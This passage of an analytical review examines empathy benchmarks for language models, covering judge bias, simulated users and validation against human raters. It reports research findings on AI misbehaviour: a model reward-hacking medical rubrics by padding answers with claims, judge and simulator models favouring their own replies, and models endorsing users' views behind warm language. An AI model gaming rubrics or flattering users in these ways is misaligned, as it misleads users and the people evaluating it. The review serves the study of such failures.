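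In mental health conversations, judge models rate empathy especially high compared with experts. *When Can We Trust LLMs in Mental Health?* (Badawi, Rahimi and colleagues, 2025) compared four judge models with three experts who had psychiatric training, all rating ten replies to each of 1,000 single messages. On a five-point scale, the models rated empathy 0.58 to 0.82 points higher than the experts did. For informativeness, the difference ranged from −0.14 to +0.46.

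Generous scoring may not distort a ranking if every model benefits equally. The judges' empathy rankings agreed well with the experts', with consistency values from 0.84 to 0.91, where 1 is perfect. But each comparison covered only nine models, and the uncertainty was large. For GPT-4o as judge, the interval ran from 0.33 to 0.89.

*EmplifAI* (2026), a study of Japanese medical dialogues, examined the replies on which the judge and human raters disagreed most. The judge gave 5 out of 5 to polite replies that presented the patient's situation positively and offered constructive solutions. The human raters were looking for emotional validation and rated the same replies very differently. Because the study selected the worst disagreements, these cases show how the judge can go wrong but not how often it does.

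A single instruction can also raise an empathy score. In *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability* (Shi, Mehreen and colleagues, 2026), GPT-4o-mini answered counselling questions under four prompts that asked for increasing warmth, and GPT-4o judged the answers. The average empathy score rose from 3.67 to 3.91, 4.18 and 4.73 out of 5. Some of the rise may reflect better answers, since warmth is part of good counselling. But the prompts added no information about the person asking, so the higher scores cannot show that the model understood anyone better.

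The evidence on length is more mixed. In *Judging the Judges* (2026), Llama and two models listed as Pro and Flash (presumably Google's Gemini) favoured padded replies, Claude slightly preferred the shorter version, and GPT-4o was almost neutral. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) found almost no length bias in any of its judges, but it used a single set of instructions and warns against treating the problem as solved. Length bias seems to depend on the judge and the question, so each benchmark has to test for it with its own judge and questions. Neither of EMPA's tests varies length separately.

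### How far a rubric helps

Judges do better when a rubric gives them specific things to look for. *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (2025) found that language models were generally reliable on the aspects of empathy where experts agreed, and much more reliable than crowdworkers. Experts agreed most about clear, observable behaviour. This supports EMPA's requirement that the judge quote evidence for each mark, but it gives less reason to trust marks such as "renews her motivation", which describe an effect inside the user.

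*What Users Cannot See* (Chi, Ganesan and colleagues, 2026) provides the strongest support for rubrics in emotional conversations. The researchers had GPT-5.6 answer 2,991 Reddit posts from people venting or asking for advice, once by default, once as a close friend and once as a therapist. Two judge models then checked each answer for nine behaviours in three groups: soothing the person, offering another way to see the situation (reframing), and endorsing the person's own account of who or what was to blame.

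The friend and the therapist both soothed more than the default model. But the friend endorsed more and reframed less, while the therapist did the reverse. Across all the answers, soothing and endorsing were almost uncorrelated (0.04), so a reply's warmth was almost no help in predicting whether it reinforced the user's view.

The two judges agreed substantially with clinically trained raters. Ordinary raters, by majority vote, noticed only 60% of the endorsements that both clinicians had identified, and they found the friend and the therapist about equally helpful. A judge with a suitable rubric can therefore catch something that ordinary readers miss. The rubric here included a direct question about the behaviour that was hard to see behind the warm language.

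A stronger judge does not make up for a rubric that omits a fault. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a model to score well on medical and scientific rubrics. Strong judges using the rubrics preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts, but strong judges without them preferred the original on 78.4%, according to *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026). About 90% of the rubric weight rewarded including some statement, so the trained model wrote longer answers with many claims. The judges without rubrics found those answers less accurate, less concise and less relevant.

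EMPA's rubric is less exposed to this problem because it has a separate scale for harm on each axis and doesn't only reward what a reply contains. It could still be fooled if a model learned to write sentences that look like evidence of deep understanding. Mahmoud and colleagues found that about a third of their judges' errors came from treating something unstated or missing as if the reply contained it. A judge could easily make the same mistake when it has to decide, before the user answers, whether a reply "removes a psychological barrier".

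Other benchmarks have added more specific defences. *EMPATH* (2026), a safety test for emotional-support chatbots, uses models from different companies as the user and the judge, and calibrates the judge against a stricter rubric. The instructions in *Emotional intelligence in large language models is fragmented* (2026) reduce the winning margin of a reply longer than 300 words. Beyond 480 words, a reply must be significantly better in content to win at all. These rules reduce the reward for padding, but they would not penalise a short, warm reply that fails to move the conversation forward.

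### A better separating test

A stronger test would vary warmth and usefulness independently. To check their empathy raters, Shi and colleagues made pairs of replies with similar content and length but different warmth. Many of the answers that Chi and colleagues collected are similarly soothing but differ in substance. Combining these two kinds of variation gives four replies to the same message, illustrated here with Xiaoyue.

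| | Moves the conversation | Leads nowhere |
|---|---|---|
| Warm | "A month of flat scores after giving up a salary would shake anyone. What did you want badly enough to quit for?" | "A month of flat scores after giving up a salary would shake anyone. I'm so glad you told me, and I'm here as long as you like." |
| Plain | "What did you quit for?" | "How many mock exams have you taken?" |

A warm reply that does not move the conversation forward is much harder to catch than a slogan, because it mentions her situation, accepts her feelings and contains nothing she dislikes. A score for empathetic language should be higher in the top row, while a score for empathetic control should be higher in the left column. If the control score differed more between rows than between columns, it would mostly be measuring language.

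EMPA's vector step might do well here. Suppose the judge gives a warm, empty reply one cognitive and one affective point each time. After six such replies, a user who started at (−6, −12, −18) would be at (0, −6, −18). Her distance from zero would fall only from 22.4 to 19.0, because the replies did not address her main need, the third coordinate. A plain sum of the marks would show 12 points of progress. This is a better argument for the vectors than the published ablation, but it needs a test with real judge marks.

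The test should also cover whole conversations, since both of EMPA's experiments score one reply at a time. Researchers could instruct a model to be warm and specific but never introduce anything new, and instruct a second copy to be brief and plain while pursuing what the user needs. Both copies would talk to the same 30 simulated users. Researchers could run the same comparison with SAGE, though the result might depend on which model plays the user, because the characters GPT-4o played tended to reward surface reassurance.

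Someone other than the judge has to decide which replies are useful. Ordinary raters are a poor choice because they missed so many endorsements, so clinically trained raters should label the replies without seeing the judge's scores. These raters could still be wrong about a particular person. For some of the pairs, researchers could send the replies to people who had described their own troubles and record what those people wrote next. This would check both the raters' labels and the judge's scores.

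## Where models fail to move the conversation

In EMPA's March 2026 ranking, scores range from 107.2 for Claude 4.6 Opus to 12.2 for Qwen 3 8B. The table shows the composite score (EPM-Q) and its three components.

| Model | Outcome | Efficiency | Stability | EPM-Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.6 Opus | 113.0 | 121.4 | 94.3 | 107.2 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 104.1 | 103.5 | 93.6 | 99.8 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 102.2 | 97.3 | 93.2 | 97.6 |
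| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 102.3 | 69.7 | 89.7 | 90.7 |
| Qwen 3 235B | 101.7 | 81.6 | 81.5 | 89.6 |
| Seed 2.0 | 104.1 | 59.9 | 85.1 | 87.6 |
| Kimi K2 | 99.0 | 70.4 | 81.3 | 86.2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 101.2 | 59.8 | 81.8 | 85.1 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 94.3 | 57.4 | 73.1 | 78.4 |
| Seed 1.6 | 41.5 | 21.0 | 55.8 | 43.1 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 37.7 | 13.4 | 52.0 | 38.5 |
| GPT-4o | 31.5 | 23.2 | 41.3 | 33.7 |
| Doubao 1.5 | 27.5 | 19.4 | 38.5 | 30.2 |
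| Qwen 3 32B | 4.4 | 25.9 | 19.6 | 14.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.0 | 27.5 | 21.0 | 14.3 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.7 | 28.3 | 15.5 | 12.2 |

Zhang and colleagues write that they evaluated 14 models, but their table has 16 rows. The two extra models are probably Qwen 3 32B and Qwen 3 8B, which are missing from the paper's model groups.

The score falls from 78.4 to 43.1 after ninth place, a much larger drop than the one between the top three models and the next six, which Zhang and colleagues emphasise. The seven models below ninth place left the average user with a larger deficit than she started with. The top nine all helped on average, so their weaknesses were how long they took and which users they failed to reach.

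### Comfort that goes nowhere

Zhang and colleagues' main example of a validation loop is ByteDance's Seed 2.0. It ties with Gemini 3 Pro on outcome, at 104.1, but scores only about 60 on efficiency and finishes sixth. In their plots of the conversations, users talking to the models ranked fourth to ninth stay near a middle level of emotional need for many turns before they make progress on understanding the problem or recovering the will to act. Most of these conversations eventually succeed.

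The researchers call this group "safe stagnators" and blame safety training. They reason that a soothing reply rarely does harm, so a cautious model keeps writing soothing replies. They did not test this explanation, and Seed's penalties suggest that the model was not especially safe. Its average penalty for inappropriate replies, converted back from EMPA's 0-to-100 scale, was 0.36 points, against 0.03 for Claude 4.6 Opus. About 17% of Seed's turns brought no positive progress, twice Claude's share.

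Some of those penalties may come from the loop, because repeating a stock phrase counts as harm under EMPA's rubric, and others from replies that misjudged the user. The judge has to quote evidence for every mark, so the researchers could check this by sorting Seed's penalised replies into the two kinds.

The efficiency score also penalizes every turn. Seed took roughly 15 turns per conversation and Claude roughly 8, but real support conversations average 17 or 18. Someone who wanted to talk for a while might not mind Seed's pace if the later turns added something.

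One pair of conversations in ETrajEval (November 2025) shows the difference between validating a feeling and changing how someone sees its cause. At turn 21, the user, the despairing project manager, receives a harsh email from another department accusing him of supplying wrong information and holding up their work. Tan and colleagues had told both models to help him reinterpret what happens to him.

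Claude Opus 4 put his self-criticism into words, in lines such as "That voice has gotten so loud it drowns out everything else". It encouraged him to observe his harsh thoughts from a distance, but mostly did not try to change his view of the email. A March 2025 version of GPT-4o sympathised too, then turned his attention to the parts of the criticism he could act on. It also built on his earlier remark that something might be worth trying. By turn 25 he was tentatively open to another view.

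Tan and colleagues picked this pair as an illustration, but the averages differ in the same direction. Across all English conversations with this strategy, the user's mood averaged 52.5 out of 100 with GPT-4o and 46.2 with Claude. Stepping back from harsh thoughts is a respectable aim in therapy, though, so Claude may have scored lower partly because it departed from its assigned strategy.

### Advice before the user feels understood

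Xiaoyue's persona card includes a plan to spend ten minutes a day reading a good piece of in-depth reporting, to remind herself what kind of person she wants to become. If a model suggested this in its second reply, the advice would be good, but she would probably hear it as one more person telling her what to do.

Zhang and colleagues think that mid-ranked models often push for action before the user feels understood, and that this provokes resistance. They compared routine and hard scenarios in which the user's main need was emotional. Seed 2.0 and Kimi K2 scored about 15 to 25 points lower on the hard ones, while the top three models stayed above 100 on both. In the top three's conversations, users usually made progress on emotional needs before they made progress on understanding and action.

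The researchers use Seed 2.0 as an example both of a model that avoids action and of one that rushes into it. Both descriptions could be right if Seed stalls with some users and hurries others, which would fit the paper's conclusion that empathy is "largely a scheduling problem". But the researchers also suggest loosening the constraints on stalling models so that they take more risks. That would probably produce more premature advice unless the model's timing also improved.

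The comparison has only about five conversations in each group, because just ten of the 30 scenarios have emotional support as the main need and those are divided into routine and hard. One conversation that fell from 100 to 10 would lower the average of five by 18 points. The order of events in successful conversations is also weak evidence of what made them succeed, because a model that is good at the task may do many other things differently. A direct test would be to instruct one model to propose a next step at turn two with half of the users and at turn six with the rest.

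ETrajEval comes closer to testing flexibility because in some conversations the model has to choose its own strategy and change it as the user's state changes. In English, the user's average mood in these conversations was 31.1 with Claude Opus 4 and 37.9 with OpenAI's o3. When Tan and colleagues assigned the same models the strategy of reinterpreting events, the averages were 46.2 and 48.6. For Qwen3-32B, the averages were almost the same (46.7 and 47.3). Tan and colleagues conclude that models are poor at adjusting their strategy in English. However, they matched each strategy to situations where it was likely to work, so the two sets of conversations involved different problems.

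Models that favor solutions can still score well. In the SAGE study of May 2025, Zhang and colleagues mapped models by whether they focused on feelings or solutions. Most of the highest scorers focused on feelings. Of the four models that mainly offered structured solutions, o3 and Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking scored above 62, while o4-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 35.9 and 32.9. The gap may exist because some models are better at detecting who wants a solution.

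On EMPA, GPT-5.2 Pro and Qwen 3 235B struggled instead with timing and proportion. When the user mainly needed to understand a problem, both models scored higher on hard scenarios than on routine ones. Zhang and colleagues suspect that these models give elaborate answers to simple difficulties. If so, someone with a small misunderstanding would get a long analysis when one sentence would have been enough.

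### Users who reject support

Every model does worse on EMPA with guarded users, the half with a high empathy threshold. Zhang and colleagues attribute the weaker models' failures largely to stock phrases such as "I understand how you feel".

With guarded users who mainly needed emotional support, Claude 4.6 Opus still scored above 105, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 Pro above 95, and every other model below 90. According to the paper's main text, all models except Claude dropped by more than 20 points in this condition, but the appendix shows a drop that large only for Seed 2.0 and Kimi K2.

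Every model, including the top three, scored lowest with guarded users who mainly needed help to act. A model has to earn such a user's trust, find out what is stopping her, and encourage her without sounding like the people she has stopped listening to. When Zhang and colleagues sorted the scenarios by difficulty instead of by how guarded the user was, scores again fell most sharply in the hard scenarios where the user mainly needed help to act. Gemini 2.5 Pro, fourth overall, scored noticeably lower there.

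The appendix describes the scores of the bottom five models in this condition as close to zero or negative. EMPA's published formula cannot produce a negative score, because none of its nine measures can fall below zero. The charts may use a different version of the score, so the order of the conditions is more reliable than the exact values.

Among guarded users, those who mainly needed someone to understand their problem lowered models' scores the least. Seed 1.6, for example, kept some of its score with these users, while its score collapsed with the other guarded users. Zhang and colleagues infer that a resistant person may accept a clear account of their situation before they accept comfort. With a more guarded Xiaoyue, a model might begin with "You're not asking how to study. You're asking whether the choice still makes sense", and offer sympathy later.

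That idea is worth testing with real people, but the scoring could have produced the same pattern. An accurate summary of a problem is less likely than a sentence of comfort to sound like a stock phrase, so it is less likely to incur EMPA's penalty for performative empathy. EMPA also deducts one point less for the most severe cognitive mistake than for the most severe emotional or motivational one.

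The gap between the top models and the rest was widest on problems involving the user's values and beliefs, where even the top three had unexpectedly poor conversations. The top nine models differed least on physical and mental health. Each subject has only five scenarios, so these differences are suggestive at best.

A model designed to play characters had no advantage. On EMPA, Doubao 1.5 Character earned nearly all its points from receptive users who wanted emotional support. A later release in the same line ranked second from last among 18 models in ETrajEval's English results. Users of a companion app may be more receptive than EMPA's characters, but some will be guarded when support matters most.

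### Keeping a limit with an angry user

EMPA's users want support, even when they reject what the model offers. In the defence scenes of EIBench (June 2026), the user wants something the model should not give. Zhu and colleagues tested 15 models, with Qwen3-Max playing the user. On their leaderboard, 0 means the user ended where she started, 100 means a realistic success, and −100 means a clear failure.

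| Model | Support | Charm | Repair | Defence | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 56.5 | 43.8 | 17.9 | −14.6 | 23.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 49.0 | 41.5 | 14.5 | −9.5 | 21.4 |
| Qwen3-Max | 45.7 | 32.0 | 14.1 | −2.4 | 20.6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 39.3 | 31.3 | 18.6 | −2.5 | 20.0 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 42.1 | 37.3 | 17.6 | −8.8 | 19.8 |
| GLM-5.1 | 44.8 | 37.9 | 19.3 | −15.2 | 19.1 |
| Qwen3.6-Max-Preview | 42.7 | 39.1 | 14.7 | −14.3 | 17.9 |
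| Gemini 3 Flash | 34.0 | 37.0 | 18.1 | −11.1 | 17.2 |
| Doubao Seed 2.0 Pro | 39.8 | 31.9 | 10.7 | −14.2 | 14.8 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 32.4 | 28.0 | 12.2 | −7.8 | 14.4 |
| Grok 4.20 Reasoning | 40.9 | 28.0 | 12.2 | −19.0 | 13.1 |
| Grok 4.20 | 38.4 | 31.0 | 5.1 | −13.5 | 13.1 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 31.4 | 21.6 | 5.2 | −16.7 | 8.4 |
| Qwen3-32B | 3.9 | 23.7 | 6.8 | −14.3 | 3.4 |
| Qwen3-8B | −43.3 | 14.6 | −35.9 | −21.4 | −22.4 |

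All 15 models scored below zero in defence, but 14 scored above zero in support. Zhu and colleagues suggest that ordinary training teaches models to be warm and encouraging, which is most of what the support and charm scenes require. In defence scenes, a model also has to refuse, explain the refusal and offer something useful within the limit.

Skill at comforting people poorly predicted skill at refusing them. Across the 15 models, the rank correlation between support and defence scores was only about 0.2. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the best support score but came eleventh in defence, almost level with Qwen3-32B, which barely helped anyone in the support scenes. A developer who tested a customer service assistant only on supportive conversations would learn little about how it handles an angry refund request.

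Zhu and colleagues take a negative score to mean that the user ended in a worse state. This is probably right for scores such as −19, but scores near zero are less clear because EIBench's anchors are unevenly spaced. In an average defence scene, the relationship score starts at 16 out of 100 and failure is near 0, so a loss of eight points counts as halfway to failure. Gemini 3.1 Pro's −2.5 means roughly that its users left as unhappy as they arrived, which is also how the researchers describe it.

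The choice of simulated user is a more serious weakness. Both models that Zhu and colleagues used to play the user favoured their own replies. Qwen3-Max ranked third when it played the user and eleventh when DeepSeek V4 Pro did. DeepSeek V4 Pro rose from tenth to second when it played the user and judged its own replies. Qwen3-Max's leading defence score of −2.4 is therefore suspect, and Gemini has the best result among models that did not also play the user.

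The overall rankings from the Qwen3-Max and DeepSeek simulated users correlated at 0.93 when each simulator's own model was left out. But Zhu and colleagues publish only average scores for the DeepSeek user, so the finding that every model fails in defence scenes depends on Qwen3-Max alone. Qwen3-Max may play angry people who are hard to calm within eight turns. Publishing the DeepSeek scores for each type of scene would show whether the models also fail in defence scenes with that user.

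Models also struggle to complete practical tasks for emotional users. *τ-Emotion-Bench* (October 2026) tests agents on tasks for simulated users in various emotional states. MiniMax-M3 averaged 37.0% over three attempts, and a reasoning version of Qwen3-235B scored 36.0%. A much smaller model, with eight billion parameters, reached 38.1% after special training. Scores rose when GLM-5.2 replaced another Qwen model as the simulated user, but strong models still had room to improve.

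### English and Chinese

ETrajEval ran its conversations in both English and Chinese. The table gives the user's average mood (BEL, here out of 100) for nine of the 18 models tested.

| Model | English | Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2 | 49.0 | 45.1 |
| GPT-4o (March 2025) | 48.9 | 43.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 47.6 | 45.3 |
| Qwen3-8B | 46.6 | 38.9 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 42.9 | 31.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 42.7 | 37.4 |
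| Claude Opus 4 | 41.4 | 34.7 |
| Doubao 1.5 Pro Character | 34.9 | 37.5 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 33.9 | 27.9 |

All but one of the 18 models, Doubao 1.5 Pro Character, scored higher in English. Across all 18, English scores were about six points higher on average. ETV, the measure that favours lifting people out of low moods, was higher in English for every model.

Tan and colleagues conclude that models give much better long-term support in English. Models from Chinese companies lost an average of 5.1 points when they switched to Chinese, compared with 6.9 for the others, and most of that small difference comes from Doubao's role-play model and Llama. This suggests that uneven training isn't the main cause. Many models learn from more English text than Chinese, but if that explained most of the gap, the Chinese companies' models should have lost much less than the others.

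The measurement could account for much of the remaining difference between the two languages. GPT-4o played the user in both and may express distress differently in Chinese. The model that estimated the user's mood was also less accurate in Chinese. Bilingual raters could check this by scoring a sample of messages in each language. Until then, the results are better for comparing models within a language than for comparing the languages.

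In both languages, mood recovered fastest when the models had instructions to redirect the user's attention. Tan and colleagues consider this realistic. The result also shows the limits of a mood score, because a distraction could cheer Xiaoyue up for an evening while leaving her just as unsure about having quit her job.

Qwen3-8B did better than Gemini 2.5 Pro in both languages on ETrajEval, but it came last on both EMPA and EIBench. ETrajEval gives the model a strategy to follow and a user who is not especially guarded, so it may miss weaknesses that the other two benchmarks expose.

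### Two versions of GPT-4o

The newest models on SAGE's leaderboard date from April 2025, so it is now mainly of historical interest. Zhang and colleagues compared its ranking of 18 models with that of Arena, a public leaderboard where people vote between answers from two anonymous models.

| Model | Version | SAGE score | SAGE rank | Arena rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-Latest | March 2025 | 79.9 | 1 | 2 |
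| GPT-4.1 | April 2025 | 68.2 | 2 | 9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | March 2025 | 62.9 | 4 | 1 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 62.7 | 5 | 2 |
| Claude 3.7 with reasoning | February 2025 | 61.3 | 8 | 21 |
| o4-mini | April 2025 | 35.9 | 13 | 10 |
| GPT-4o | August 2024 | 31.8 | 16 | 45 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 29.0 | 17 | 12 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | September 2024 | 19.1 | 18 | 56 |

In Zhang and colleagues' table, the SAGE and Arena scores of the 18 models have a rank correlation of about 0.77, so general quality predicted much of a model's SAGE result. This contradicts their conclusion that social skill is "orthogonal to generic helpfulness", or unrelated to it. Some models did rank very differently on the two. GPT-4.1 was ninth on Arena but second on SAGE, while o1 did much better on Arena than on SAGE.

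Extra reasoning gave mixed results. It raised Claude 3.7 from 54.8 to 61.3, but o1 scored slightly lower than the older GPT-4o. Longer output didn't guarantee a better conversation. o3 used 13,300 tokens (words or word fragments) per conversation and scored 17 points lower than GPT-4o-Latest, which used about 3,300.

GPT-4o can lead one ranking and trail in another because OpenAI changed the model behind the name over time. On the same test with the same simulated users, the March 2025 version scored 48 points higher than the August 2024 version. With the older version, 51 users became so unhappy that they left, and seven reached the maximum score. With the newer version, four left and 51 reached the maximum.

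ETrajEval tested the March 2025 version of GPT-4o, which came second in English. EMPA, where GPT-4o came twelfth, gives no version date. If Zhang and colleagues tested the August 2024 version, that would help explain the low score, but the difference between SAGE and EMPA could also contribute. SAGE rewards any reply that makes the user feel better, while EMPA's judge is told to penalize formulaic comfort. Running both dated versions on EMPA would separate the two explanations.

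### Is the gap closing?

On EMPA, newer models do far better than older ones from the same companies. Seed's score rose from 43.1 with version 1.6 to 87.6 with version 2.0, and OpenAI's rose from 33.7 with GPT-4o to 97.6 with GPT-5.2 Pro. The top three models removed 95% to 99% of the average user's deficit, in scenarios that the designers built as a stress test.

This is hard to reconcile with Zhang and colleagues' conclusion that a persistent gap separates empathetic language from empathetic control. Their results show a gap between models. The best models nearly resolve the scenarios, the middle group slowly gets most of the way, and the rest do harm. EMPA also has no separate score for language, so it cannot show that any model's language is better than its control. Xia and colleagues' comparison comes closer to supporting the claim, because two models with the same top mark for empathy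 had very different SAGE scores.

The high EMPA scores may also depend on the judge. *Evolving Support Priorities in Empathetic Reinforcement Learning* (September 2026) reports that a specially trained model scored 95.8 on EMPA with DeepSeek V4 Pro as judge, 83.5 with Gemini 2.5 Pro and 38.4 with GPT-5.5. In EMPA's published ranking, a score of 95.8 would put the model just behind GPT-5.2 Pro, and 38.4 would put it beside Llama 3.3 70B.

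The trained model beat the same earlier system under every judge, but its lead ranged from 13 to 55 points. Claims that models have almost solved EMPA depend on absolute scores, which Gemini 2.5 Pro assigned in the original ranking. If GPT-5.5 is as strict with Claude 4.6 Opus as it was with the trained model, the best models may be much further from resolving the scenarios than the ranking suggests. Rescoring the top three models' saved conversations with GPT-5.5 would test this without running new conversations.

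EIBench's results are less favorable for support as well. Claude Sonnet 4.6, the best model in the support scenes, got a little over halfway from the starting point to a realistic success. EIBench leaves less room for slow progress than EMPA because it limits conversations to eight turns and doesn't allow a strategy to be repeated. The two benchmarks also tested different Claude models, so their results don't directly contradict each other, but they make it hard to call even ordinary support solved.

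In defence scenes, none of the leading models improved the user's state on average when Qwen3-Max simulated the user. Training may partly explain this failure. After training on EIBench's own scenarios, Qwen3-8B raised its defence score from −21.4 to 0.2, above all 15 models on the leaderboard. A small model could therefore learn to stop making the user's state worse, at least for the simulated user it trained with.

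Results from real conversations show little sign of steady progress. *AttuneBench* (May 2026) tests whether models recognise emotional cues, follow changes of mood and adapt to feedback. According to the benchmark's *Analysis* page, 11 models averaged between 49.7 and 54.9 across 200 conversations. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 54.9 and its successor, Opus 4.7, scored 53.7. Qwen 2.5 72B, which came last on SAGE, scored 52.2, while GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, the top two on EIBench, both scored 50.2.

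AttuneBench tests several skills, and Qwen's results on them differed widely. According to the AttuneBench site, Qwen was the strongest model on measures that cover the whole conversation. But when each model drafted its own replies, Qwen scored lowest, nine points below the next model. It could follow a conversation well and still write poor replies, which is the opposite of the gap that Zhang and colleagues describe. A model needs both skills to steer well, and a single average can hide which one it lacks.

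None of these leaderboards includes a model released after June 2026. For newer models, the most informative results would come from EIBench's defence scenes, run with a second simulated user, and from EMPA's guarded users who need help to act, scored by a stricter judge.

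## Do the scores agree with real people?

Apart from AttuneBench, nearly every score so far comes from language models talking to each other and judging the result. Such a score can be consistent and hard to inflate with slogans but still be wrong about what helps a person. SAGE, EMPA and EIBench all attempt to check their scores against people, and other researchers have followed real users through conversations or for weeks afterwards.

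### SAGE's emotion score and its own reasoning

SAGE's strongest-looking result is a correlation of 0.82 between the simulated user's final emotion and scores on the Barrett-Lennard Relationship Inventory. Counselling researchers use this questionnaire to assess whether a helper is sincere and understands, respects and accepts the client, but no clients filled it in for SAGE.

Zhang and colleagues had DeepSeek-V3 rate how well the simulated user's private thoughts fitted 12 statements from the inventory. DeepSeek-V3 also plays SAGE's users by default, so the same model might write that a reply ignored what the character did, take six points off the emotion score for that reason, and later read that thought and give a low rating for understanding. It would be strange if the emotion scores and the ratings didn't agree. The correlation shows that the emotion score fits the reasoning behind it,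 but it doesn't show how a person would feel.

The emotion score also has a correlation of 0.79 with ratings of the conversation for natural flow, attentiveness and depth of connection. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote these criteria and DeepSeek-V3 applied them. Both correlations are based on only ten tested models.

A small human check in the same paper is better evidence. Four people looked at 100 points in conversations, were given everything the simulated user knew, and judged whether its emotion should go up or down. The simulated user's emotion moved in the direction an individual annotator chose 85% of the time, and in the direction the majority chose 90% of the time. The annotators agreed with each other only 79% of the time, so the simulator did about as well as this test could measure.

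The test covers only the direction of each change, though, while a SAGE score also depends on the size. Zhang and colleagues don't report how many of the 100 replies should have raised the user's emotion, so we can't tell how well someone would do by always giving the same answer. The annotators also knew the character's hidden intention. If a character secretly wants praise and receives five tips, most readers will expect disappointment. The annotators' agreement shows that the simulated user follows its instructions sensibly, not that a real person with the same problem would react that way.

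For a second question, annotators read the simulator's reasoning and said whether its conclusion was reasonable. They said yes 90% of the time, but reading a plausible argument for a conclusion makes it easier to agree with.

### Asking people to become the persona

EMPA asked much more of its annotators. Each one studied a persona card until they could respond as that person, then read a conversation and rated every turn from that person's point of view. They judged whether the reply picked up what the person had left unsaid, whether it felt accepting, and whether it moved from sympathy to concrete help.

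The annotators disagreed substantially. Zhang and colleagues report neither agreement figures nor the number of conversations. They decided not to treat the ratings as ground truth and relied instead on the persona flip and the replacement test, neither of which uses human ratings.

They blame the task, because annotators struggled to imagine being an elite climber, a patient with a rare disease or someone full of self-loathing, and fell back on stereotypes. The same reply can also comfort one person and patronise another. Annotators' values and their mood that day affected the ratings too.

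People are often poor at working out what a stranger wanted to hear. In a pilot for *AttuneBench*, three annotators read seven conversations and tried to predict which replies the original participants had preferred. They were right between 50% and 72% of the time, when guessing would give 50%.

But if the task is that hard, EMPA's score is in doubt too, because its judge model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, also has to rate each reply from the persona's point of view. If people can't tell how a climber would feel, there is little reason to assume that the model can, even if its answers are consistent. Zhang and colleagues may have explained why their pilot failed, but EMPA's score still hasn't been validated against people. Their appendix also refers readers to a reliability analysis in the experiments section, but that section contains only the flip, the replacement test and the ablation.

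Disagreement between annotators doesn't make validation impossible, because averaging reduces noise. If r is the correlation between two annotators' ratings, the reliability of an average over k annotators is

k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

Even if annotators' ratings correlated with each other at only 0.3, the average of ten annotators' ratings would have a reliability of 0.81. Zhang and colleagues are right that a few annotators could not confirm the small score changes in the persona flip. But ten might well show whether conversations with Claude 4.6 Opus, which scores 107, feel better than those with GPT-4o, which scores 34. Averaging wouldn't remove a stereotype that all ten shared, so the researchers would still need annotators who resemble the characters. For some characters, these should be easy to find. Many people have left a job to study for an entrance exam, as Xiaoyue did, and they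 could read her conversations without having to imagine her situation.

### People in the simulator's place

EIBench has the most direct comparison of simulated users with people. Zhu and colleagues gave human annotators the profiles that the simulator normally receives and had them play the user. Each annotator chatted with two anonymous models side by side and chose the one that had handled the scenario better. They considered how they had felt in the role and the goal of the scene, such as calming an angry customer or rebuilding trust.

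Zhu and colleagues ran a trial round and kept the 42 annotators who agreed with experts on more than 70% of the checked items. These annotators made 4,416 comparisons, and each of the 15 models took part in at least 450. The researchers converted the votes into Elo ratings, the system used to rank chess players. Gemini 3.1 Pro came first with 1616 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 fourth with 1548. With that gap, people would be expected to choose Gemini over Claude about 60% of the time.

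The human ranking correlated at 0.82 with the ranking from the simulated Qwen3-Max user and at 0.70 with the ranking from the simulated DeepSeek V4 Pro user, again excluding models that were scoring themselves. The two simulators' rankings correlated more strongly with each other, at 0.93. Agreement between simulators is therefore a poor substitute for agreement with people, perhaps because language models miss some of the same things.

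| Model | Rank with Qwen3-Max as user | Rank with DeepSeek V4 Pro as user | Rank with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4 | 5 | 1 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 8 | 10 | 2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| Qwen3-Max | 3 | 11 | 8 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 10 | 2 | 9 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 5 | 4 | 10 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 13 | 8 | 12 |
| Qwen3-32B | 14 | 14 | 14 |
| Qwen3-8B | 15 | 15 | 15 |

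Some of the agreement with people comes from the two small Qwen models, which finish last in all three rankings. Without those two, the correlations recalculated from the published ranks fall from 0.82 to 0.71 and from 0.70 to 0.52. With Qwen3-Max left out, the same nine models lead both its ranking and the human one, but the correlation among those nine is only about 0.35. Correlations usually shrink when the models are closer in ability. Still, a developer choosing a model for a product would probably be choosing among those nine, and the simulator's ranking is little help in predicting which of them people would prefer.

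Zhu and colleagues read some of the conversations to find out why the Gemini models did better with people than with the simulators. Gemini often used phrases such as "let's figure this out together", which put it on the user's side, while Claude more often sounded like an outside helper. Kimi sometimes printed an inner monologue in the middle of a reply, which several annotators found unnatural. If Zhu and colleagues are right, the simulators' scores leave out something that matters to people. But Gemini's phrases are also clearly empathetic language, so people may have voted partly for wording that a measure of control should ignore.

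The annotators were also acting out situations they weren't really in, such as being refused a refund. They typed their own messages and reacted to the replies as they arrived, which is more realistic than rating a finished conversation. But in a defence scene, an annotator plays a customer who wants the money and then votes partly on whether the model kept to the policy. A real customer is unlikely to favour a model for doing that.

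A choice between two models also can't show whether either of them helped, because both may have left the user angrier. This matters most for the finding that all 15 models leave users worse off in defence scenes. Zhu and colleagues don't publish the human votes by type of scene, and even if they did, the votes would show only which model did less badly.

### Do simulators favour their own replies?

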